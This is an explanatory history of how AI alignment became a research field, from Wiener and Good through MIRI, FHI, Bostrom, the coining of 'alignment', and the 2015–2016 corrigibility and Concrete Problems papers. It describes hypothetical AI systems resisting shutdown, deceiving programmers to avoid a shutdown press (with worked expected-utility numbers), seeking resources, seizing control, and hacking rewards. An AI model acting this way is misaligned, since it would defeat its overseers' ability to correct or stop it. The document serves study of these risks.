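# How AI alignment became a named research field, from a few researchers to conference workshops by 2018

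## What the alignment problem is, and who was concerned with it before 2014

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose objectives and behaviour match what people intend, and also the name of the research field that works on it. Around 2014 a few people worked on the problem, most of them at two small institutes, one in California and one at Oxford. By 2018 the field had a settled name, research agendas, teams in universities and companies, and workshops at the main conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through data or experience. "AI safety" is a wider label for preventing harm from AI systems, though some writers use it as a synonym for alignment.

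Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a simple example of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory keeps making bottles after people stop buying them, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the owner wants profit, and productivity is a good measure of profit only as long as the bottles sell.

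In their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, a machine that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with that criminal. Most early writers had humanity as a whole in mind.

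### Wiener's warning and Good's explosion

Wiener's article, which began as a lecture in December 1959, argued against what he thought was a widespread belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and so must always remain under its maker's control. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the learning method but had not foreseen the resulting strategy.

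Wiener then noted that people control machines through feedback, by watching, judging and correcting them. If a machine acts faster than its operator can follow, the operator may not know to turn it off until it is too late. He warned that in such cases people must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. His most serious example was a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He also compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants both intelligence and obedience, and doubted that anyone could fully have both.

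Wiener's article owes much of its place in the history of alignment to hindsight. In 2013, Jonah Sinick posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk, and remarked on the article's overlap with what the forum's members had been saying.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the reason later writers used for treating the problem as urgent. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent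 machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the economic worth of John Maynard Keynes, though he conceded that "the sign is uncertain". He mentioned the condition that the machine be docile in a single clause and spent most of the paper on how a brain-like machine might handle memory and meaning. He did find it curious that people so seldom made the point about the last invention outside science fiction.

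### The two institutes

The first organisation to work on the problem was founded, according to its own published history, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice carried by the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky described its long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity, a term for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast.

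Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence, meaning a machine intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field, would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI dates its turn to alignment research to those years, although the word "alignment" came more than a decade later. The change may not have been so clear-cut. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms remained "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" through 2006. Burden and colleagues could not tell exactly when the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. Yudkowsky probably still meant to build it, and had come to see safety as the hard part.

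Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both AI that benefits humanity and the study of how to make it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set two constraints that shaped a lot of later work. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail once the AI improved. Designers should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. These constraints rule out relying on confinement or deception, so safety has to come from the system's own goals. Wiener had told people to be careful about the purpose they put into a machine, and Yudkowsky made choosing and building in that purpose a design problem of its own.

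Yudkowsky also discussed a story that sceptics told about literal-minded machines. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He replied that everyone who hears the story recognises the outcome as unfriendly. People already know the standard that the instruction left out, so if designers could build an AI that fully understood this standard, they might not need to write an instruction without loopholes.

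*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a standard for the AI, which was to act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, insofar as those wishes agree. Burden and colleagues ask how much agreement would be enough, and point out that Yudkowsky offered more a philosophy of design than a blueprint. Bill Hibbard, who published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, had raised a different objection in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), where he called it a fundamental error to neglect the political process. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations Congress might adopt to be "completely unworkable".

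The second institute was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that a small portion of James Martin's gift to Oxford paid for it. The gift, of over £70 million, was then the largest in the university's history. Bostrom told the magazine that FHI was "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions, including existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). The *FHI Final Report* describes a multidisciplinary group, set up at first for only three years, with members from philosophy, computer science and mathematics. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

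### Why a harmless goal may not be enough

Wiener's factory owner goes bankrupt because he notices too late. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a reason to expect trouble even if the owner notices in time. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that an AI system with harmless goals could still be harmful.

The bottle factory illustrates his argument. Suppose the factory's controller can make plans, and its only goal is to produce as many bottles as possible. If the owner switches it off, it will produce fewer bottles, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets him reach the switch. If he tries to replace the goal with a better one, future bottle production will fall, so plans that protect the old goal also score higher. So do plans that acquire more glass, more electricity or better planning software, because each would raise output. The controller's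 tendencies to preserve itself and gather resources follow from its goal and its ability to plan, without anyone programming them in, and they would follow just as well from a goal of making shoes or proving theorems.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

 He was describing what happens by default, and leaving room for designers to do something about it.

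Bostrom put these pieces together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its argument, as Burden and colleagues summarise it, has three main parts:

- **Intelligence does not fix goals.** Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Nobody can count on a clever machine to arrive at humane aims by being clever.
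- **Different goals lead to similar behaviour.** Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". It extends Omohundro's drives: self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any end.
- **Goals are hard to state.** A system may achieve exactly what its makers asked for in a way they would hate, which Bostrom called "perverse instantiation".

His best-known illustration is a superintelligence with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and prevents anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown does not remove the danger. If the system scores 1 for having made a million and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the system may have miscounted,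 so another count always raises the expected score a little. The objective does not penalize extra counting, so the system has an incentive to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Burden and colleagues allow that further repairs might make this one task safe, but the same work would be needed for every task that people care about more than paperclips.

Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the difficulty of keeping a superintelligent system from acting against its makers' interests. His argument relies heavily on the assumption that such a system would act to maximise an expected score. Burden and colleagues note that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book, while AI researchers disagreed about it.

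### Why mainstream AI research took little notice

Most accounts of this neglect come from people who regretted it. A writer at GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities, thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and called it a shame that many "laugh off such discussion". But the writer did not think donating to the Singularity Institute was a good use of money.

The idea's associations were one difficulty. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two leading writers on the singularity, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". When MIRI (2013) explained its choice of a new name, it reported that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow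 or "partisan".

A better reason, and I think the main one on this evidence, is that AI researchers could do little with the idea.

The early arguments were about machines that did not exist, and Burden and colleagues observe that this speculation had neither a formal framework nor observations to support it. Until 2012, researchers could not scale up neural networks, the technique behind most later progress. Working AI systems did narrow tasks, so even a researcher who accepted Omohundro's argument had no system to test it on.

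The group was also tiny. MIRI (2013) listed four participants in what it later called its first research workshop, in November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees. A month later, the Singularity Institute's director announced in its *December 2012 Newsletter* a move from building a community of supporters to research. He counted more than 30 research papers to date, a modest output for twelve years.

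Early work on the problem did receive a little notice. In December 2009, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. Shane Legg, who had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute, later co-founded one of the leading AI companies.

### Organisations and dates

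That company was DeepMind, which Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Three more organisations joined MIRI and FHI in the field in the years that followed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that organised the field's best-known early conferences. OpenAI is an AI developer that began with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

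Histories disagree about some dates. Burden and colleagues and a summary on Timelines Wiki both say MIRI changed its name in 2012. The institute agreed to the change in December 2012, when it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. It announced the new name on 30 January 2013 and, according to its *Transparency and Financials* page, used the old one until February. The dates below for later organisations and conferences come from Timelines Wiki.

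- **27 July 2000:** Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- **15 June 2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford.
- **3 March 2008:** Omohundro presents "The Basic AI Drives" at the University of Memphis.
- **30 January 2013:** The Singularity Institute announces its new name, MIRI.
- **July to September 2014:** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears.
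- **2–5 January 2015:** FLI holds its first AI safety conference, in Puerto Rico.
- **11 December 2015:** OpenAI's founders announce it to the public.
- **21 June 2016:** Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- **August 2016:** CHAI opens at Berkeley.
- **5–8 January 2017:** FLI holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California.
- **2018:** The Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, both start.

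## How the problem got its name

In the middle of 2014 the problem had two names. Yudkowsky had coined "Friendly AI" thirteen years earlier, and MIRI still used it. Bostrom's "control problem" reached a wide readership that summer with *Superintelligence*. By the end of the year Stuart Russell and MIRI had both published work that used a different word, "alignment". Texts from those months date the change to within a few weeks, but they don't show who first suggested the word, and later recollections conflict.

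### The texts of late 2014

MIRI spent that autumn drafting a technical research agenda. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who later checked the drafts, they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI had already used "aligned" as an ordinary adjective before adopting it as a name. Bensinger reported that the drafters had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch, and some older MIRI papers mentioned in passing that an AI might be aligned with human values.

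A public argument about AI began during those same four weeks. On 14 November the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that fear of a machine takeover was a new form of religious belief, and that it hid real harms, such as the failure to pay the translators whose work makes automatic translation possible. Edge's editor invited replies of up to 500 words. Russell, whose textbook most AI students knew, sent one before the end of the month, after most of the other contributors had sent theirs.

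FHI reprinted the core of Russell's reply on its site. Russell was worried about a machine that makes very good decisions, rather than one that becomes conscious and turns evil. By "good" he meant scoring highly on a utility function, a numerical measure of outcomes that a human designer has presumably written down. He wrote that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

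He gave a mathematical reason why a small mismatch could matter a great deal. A system that controls *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a self-driving car whose objective depends only on journey time will sacrifice any amount of fuel, comfort or pedestrian safety to arrive a second sooner.

Russell concluded that AI researchers should change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He added that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. He did not define the phrase or present it as new. He may have been using it in conversation for some time, or adapted it from "aligned" in the previous sentence.

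Other institutes noticed the reply quickly. FHI presented it as describing its own position. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Russell advised, summarised his argument on 8 December 2014 in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

MIRI released its agenda two weeks later, on 23 December, with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or "aligned" for short, if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It also used the noun "alignment" without explanation, and referred to finding a design that is "alignable in the first place".

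### Who proposed the word

Russell's "value alignment problem" therefore appeared in print about a month before MIRI's "aligned". It is harder to establish who used the word first in private. MIRI was already responding to the Edge discussion on 18 November, two days before the date Bensinger gives for the changed draft. Someone at MIRI could have taken the word from Russell's reply, if Edge had posted it by then. MIRI and Russell could also have settled on it beforehand.

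Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it in public. After a brief talk with Yudkowsky, he later gave a fuller account, in which both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" now that a real field was forming, and both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both started using it. Bensinger told readers to treat his summary with caution, because Nate Soares, the agenda's first author, had skimmed it and found that it did not quite match his own memory.

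However, a commenter who hosted Russell at an event and asked him about the name reports that he said he had not coined it. The commenter gives neither the exact question nor the exact answer, so it is unclear whether Russell was denying credit for "alignment", "value alignment" or the discovery of the problem itself.

The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Russell could have proposed a word to MIRI that he had picked up elsewhere and never thought of as his own. One possible source is a 2002 paper for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, in which Shapiro and Shachter wrote about "value alignment" between users and software agents. The paper had only 18 citations some two decades later, and nobody has shown that Russell read it.

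Other evidence weighs slightly against Bensinger's fuller version. Someone else remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field, which would mean that MIRI's search went beyond one conversation. Russell is also supposed to have disliked the name "control", but he later used it for the whole subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay whose title is also the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He may have changed his mind by then.

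The documents support crediting Russell as the first person known to have published "the value alignment problem" as a name for the danger from highly capable AI, and MIRI as the first to build a research programme around the word "alignment". It is plausible that Russell personally gave MIRI the word, but the only evidence for this is recollection.

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

One reason MIRI shortened Russell's phrase, Bensinger explained, was to keep readers from mistaking "value learning", the problem of getting a machine to learn what people value, for the whole alignment problem. Soares and Fallenstein had divided the alignment problem into three challenges: building a system that reliably pursues its goals, making it tolerate its programmers' mistakes, and specifying goals that are good for people. Value learning is part of the third challenge.

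He also thought the longer phrase was confusing. "Value alignment" can suggest that people and machines each have values that someone has to bring together. In everyday English, values belong to people, and "goals" or "preferences" sound more neutral for a machine. Yudkowsky had also long reserved "values" for what humanity truly prefers.

Russell faced a related misunderstanding for years. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replied to the charge that alignment researchers want to install one universal set of values in machines. He said he knew of nobody in the field who believed in such a set. The article also quotes *Human Compatible*, where he called this the "first and most common misunderstanding" of his proposal and listed the questions it raised, such as who gets to decide the values.

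The choice of words reflected a difference in emphasis. In slides on value alignment, Russell listed the obvious difficulties (people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ between individuals and cultures) and foresaw "moral philosophy as a major industry". According to Bensinger, MIRI's researchers came to see moral philosophy as a distraction from the engineering.

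One reader of Russell's reply noticed at the time that a name without "Friendly" in it also had a practical appeal. A company with a self-modifying trading program would see little use in an institute for the friendliness of AI, but it might be very interested in research on keeping a program's goals fixed while the program rewrites itself, since the company's profits would depend on that. The reader thought either description could fit the same work at MIRI, and suggested "AI goal alignment problem" as a possible brand.

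### From MIRI to the rest of the field

Yudkowsky took up the new name in *AI alignment* (2015), a page on the explanatory website Arbital. He credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem", but used that term only for what he considered the main subproblem, matching an AI's preferences to human ones. He wanted "AI alignment" for the field as a whole, though early versions of the page also called the field "value alignment theory". He kept revising the page until January 2017, so its final wording is weak evidence of how he wrote in 2015.

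He compared alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction, which engineers still have to do after they have built it. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. Russell had made much the same point on Edge when he compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion research.

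By 2016 MIRI had two agendas with a form of "align" in their titles. That July it renamed the 2014 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from the newer *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, according to *Revisions*, MIRI's list of changes to its papers.

Paul Christiano, one of the four participants in MIRI's 2012 workshop, was slower to adopt the term "alignment". He had followed Bostrom in writing about "the AI control problem", and he published a blog called *AI Control*. He took "alignment" to mean working out how to build systems that share human values, including clarifying what those values are. In an email thread, Bensinger suggested that he adopt the term and explained that it referred instead to what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates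 work to another that may have different aims, in this case when developers delegate to the AI they build. Christiano still preferred "control" in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed his blog *AI Alignment*.

Two launches in 2018 firmly established the name. In April, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent out the first Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, and the Alignment Forum opened in July. In November, researchers at DeepMind wrote about an "agent alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting agents to behave as their users intend. Wikipedia's editors did not replace "motivation control" with "alignment" until April 2020.

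Burden and colleagues credit the research centres and online communities of Yudkowsky and Bostrom's period with making the vocabulary more standardised. The word "alignment" did become more standard, but there was much less agreement on what it meant.

### One word for different problems

For Russell, alignment concerned a machine's objectives. In his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, he described one way to get them right, called inverse reinforcement learning. A machine watches how someone behaves and infers the reward function, the numerical score that the person seems to be trying to maximise. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee each morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns how to act so that the owner's values are satisfied, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell later used alignment in the same sense when he wrote for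 OpenMind that the most likely source of trouble was "a failure of value alignment", in which people give machines objectives that imperfectly match their own.

Yudkowsky defined AI alignment far more broadly on his Arbital page, as the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This covers anything that helps, including limiting what a system can do and "boxing", or confining a system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels. Bensinger traces the split with Russell to the older name, "Friendly AI". The two sides discovered that Russell had taken it to mean an AI with good goals that defers to people, while MIRI had taken it to mean good behaviour, however designers achieve it.

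MIRI's own use of "aligned" also changed. The introduction to its 2014 agenda uses the word ambiguously. Soares and Fallenstein's definition includes reliability, but a few paragraphs later they write that reliable designs are beneficial only if they are aligned, as though alignment meant only having the right goals. By July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators".

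Bensinger says that in practice the institute came to use "aligned" to mean something close to "aimable". Its researchers no longer expected the first advanced AI to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, as Yudkowsky had planned, and they posed a deliberately unphilosophical test instead. The AI would have to produce two strawberries that were identical down to the cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive.

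The narrowest definition comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano had in mind a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because "aligned" in this sense describes only motives.

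Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He calls the AI aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. An aligned AI would also try to find out what H wants, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying it would be to ask. It could misjudge when to ask, too.

Christiano's definition differs most clearly from Yudkowsky's when people manage to get useful work out of a hostile AI locked in a secure box. If all goes well, this is a success for alignment under Yudkowsky's definition but not under Christiano's. Christiano uses "alignment" only for avoiding the difference in preferences altogether, and "control" for coping with an AI that has the wrong preferences.

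Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine learning system, and he warned against equating a system's motives with the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to pin down, and considered clarifying it part of the problem.

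Christiano had not always defined alignment so narrowly. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research he wanted to fund, he defined it as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is close to the broad sense. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the narrow sense "intent alignment".

### The argument over the broad use

Supporters of the broad definition say it keeps researchers' attention on the result. If alignment means only good motives, a researcher may neglect a useful technique because it falls outside the definition, or solve the motive problem and find that it was not the one that mattered. They can also point out that Yudkowsky's broad definition had been public for some time before Christiano narrowed the word.

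Bensinger attributes another argument, a moral one, to Yudkowsky. If the field's name meant only doing what an operator wants, even a bad operator, idealistic young people might conclude that alignment research is about making AI useful to the powerful, and that they should go elsewhere to do good with AI.

Christiano replied that the broad definition excludes almost nothing, because most people who work on AI believe their work will help produce good outcomes. Research on AI ethics would count as alignment, and so would making systems more capable, if that improved the odds of a good result. He argued that people who define the word that way cannot complain when others stretch it. He also disputed that the broad definition came first, citing MIRI's 2014 phrase about reliably pursuing beneficial goals as an early example of narrower use. That phrase only partly supports him, given how Soares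 and Fallenstein wavered.

His better argument was about how to divide the work. He thought that getting a system to try to help was more urgent than settling what people ultimately want, and would probably need entirely different techniques. He wanted a term that kept the two problems separate, whatever term people chose.

Critics of the narrow definition answer that good intentions are not enough, because a capable system that means well could still devise a sophisticated but mistaken plan, with catastrophic results for its user. Defenders agree that this is possible in theory, but would be surprised to see it in a system trained specifically to accept correction.

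The disagreement had little practical effect for the researchers at first. Christiano judged that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his definition. He and others on the forum roughly settled on a compromise that covered making an AI try to do the right thing, or coping with the problems that follow when it tries to do the wrong thing. This included boxing again. The compromise did not replace either definition. LessWrong's wiki still had Yudkowsky's wording in February 2025, in his entry *AI alignment*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the first essay in his series on how to solve the alignment problem to define which version of the problem he meant.

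## The papers that turned the concern into research questions

Researchers could disagree about the meaning of "alignment" and still work on the same problems, as long as somebody stated those problems precisely. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written at length about why a superintelligence might be dangerous, but even a graduate student who agreed with them would have struggled to find a thesis topic in their work. Between 2014 and 2018, a few groups of researchers supplied such topics. MIRI's researchers mostly wanted theorems about ideal agents, while researchers at Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities wanted problems they could study in existing machine learning systems.

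### MIRI's agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein wrote much of MIRI's first agenda as a series of "technical problems", each stated in a question or two with a pointer to further reading. MIRI listed six supporting papers, one for each main area.

The agenda gives an example of why testing is not enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to find much stranger solutions, so they wanted designers to know precisely what problem a system solves and why it should succeed outside the tests.

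MIRI's researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which searches every possible sequence of moves and works backwards from the results. No computer can search them all, but programmers who know the ideal can say what their shortcuts approximate. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence, and four of its six research topics were about finding one.

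Research on world models starts from the fact that a real machine is part of the world it reasons about, whereas the standard theory treats an agent and its environment as separate. Another problem is how to translate a goal from one theory of the world to another. If designers define a goal in terms of diamond, described as a certain arrangement of atoms, and the system then adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, there must be a way to identify which states of the new theory contain diamond.

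The example from decision theory is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The copy will make the same choice as the agent, so cooperating gives the better result. But an agent using a standard causal calculation treats the copy's choice as fixed, and therefore defects.

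Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows. Someone may know every part of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, yet not have time to work out which chute the ball will land in. Standard probability theory assumes that they would know. The last of the four topics, "Vingean reflection", is named after Vernor Vinge and deals with systems that design smarter successors. If a system could check in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The system also cannot simply reason that its successor is sound because both use the same logic, since Gödel's theorems show that a sufficiently powerful consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency.

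The two remaining topics were tolerance of human error and value learning. In value learning, if programmers label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits the labels may favour human-shaped dolls that look happy. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method for finding the distinctions the examples leave open and checking them with a person.

A logician could start on several of these questions immediately, without a powerful AI system to experiment on. It was much less certain whether the answers would ever help anyone build a safe system.

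### Why a shutdown button is not enough

*Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, gave the agenda's question about human error its fullest treatment. It defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Omohundro's argument about drives suggests that most systems would resist correction.

"Corrigibility" first dismissed two simple remedies. One is to penalise deception. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The other remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose its instructions are to find out what gives people internal satisfaction and maximise that. It might study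 whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The paper then reduces the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The utility function should make it shut down after a press, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. In all other respects, it should pursue its normal goal.

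The obvious design is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If deceiving the programmers lowers its normal utility by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it deceives them.

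A larger reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, normal work gives the agent an expected utility of 15. If it gives up 1 unit to alarm the programmers, so that they press the shutdown button with a probability of 90%, its expected utility rises to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent might therefore do harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

With these numbers, neither trick benefits the agent if the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If using a trick lowers the agent's reward by only 0.1, the range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.03. The programmers would therefore have to match the shutdown reward almost exactly to the value of carrying on. That value changes as the agent works; for example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown.

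Armstrong's technique of "utility indifference" adjusts the reward automatically. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

correction = E[normal utility | no press] − E[shutdown utility | press]

Here E is the expected value given the agent's first action. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's final action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down. The expected total is the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up any value, however little, to change the chance of a press.

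This correction works for the deception in the example above, but Soares and colleagues found two serious faults. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and it would take slightly more work to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. The agent will not do that work, because the correction compensates it no matter how badly a shutdown would then go.

A coin toss shows the other fault. The agent receives 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula values each plan at what the agent expects to receive if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The plan therefore scores 10, although heads is no more likely than before. An agent that can't reach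 its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin example, but they saw no clear remedy for the machinery example. They wanted a small case in which a proposed solution could visibly fail, and did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent. The case was still in use in January 2026, when Nayebi (2026) restated their five requirements at a workshop.

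### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Eighteen months after MIRI's agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the danger in terms that machine learning researchers already used. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Many of its examples concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposes experiments that researchers could start on.

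| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | An experiment they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have an agent move a block through a room of vases, with a new layout each time |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perceptions |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because it cannot ask people about every object | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of episodes |
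| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with disasters that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having seen one before | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent makes it unreliable |

Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by what goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight covers cases where the designer can judge whether behaviour is good, but doing so often is impractical. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is correct and the problem comes from how the system learns.

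The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) shows how quickly a simple idea can become a research problem. A designer could penalise a robot for any difference between the room's current and starting states, but the robot would then resist all change, including changes that people make. Another option is to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot's power to influence its surroundings. However, one standard measure counts a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

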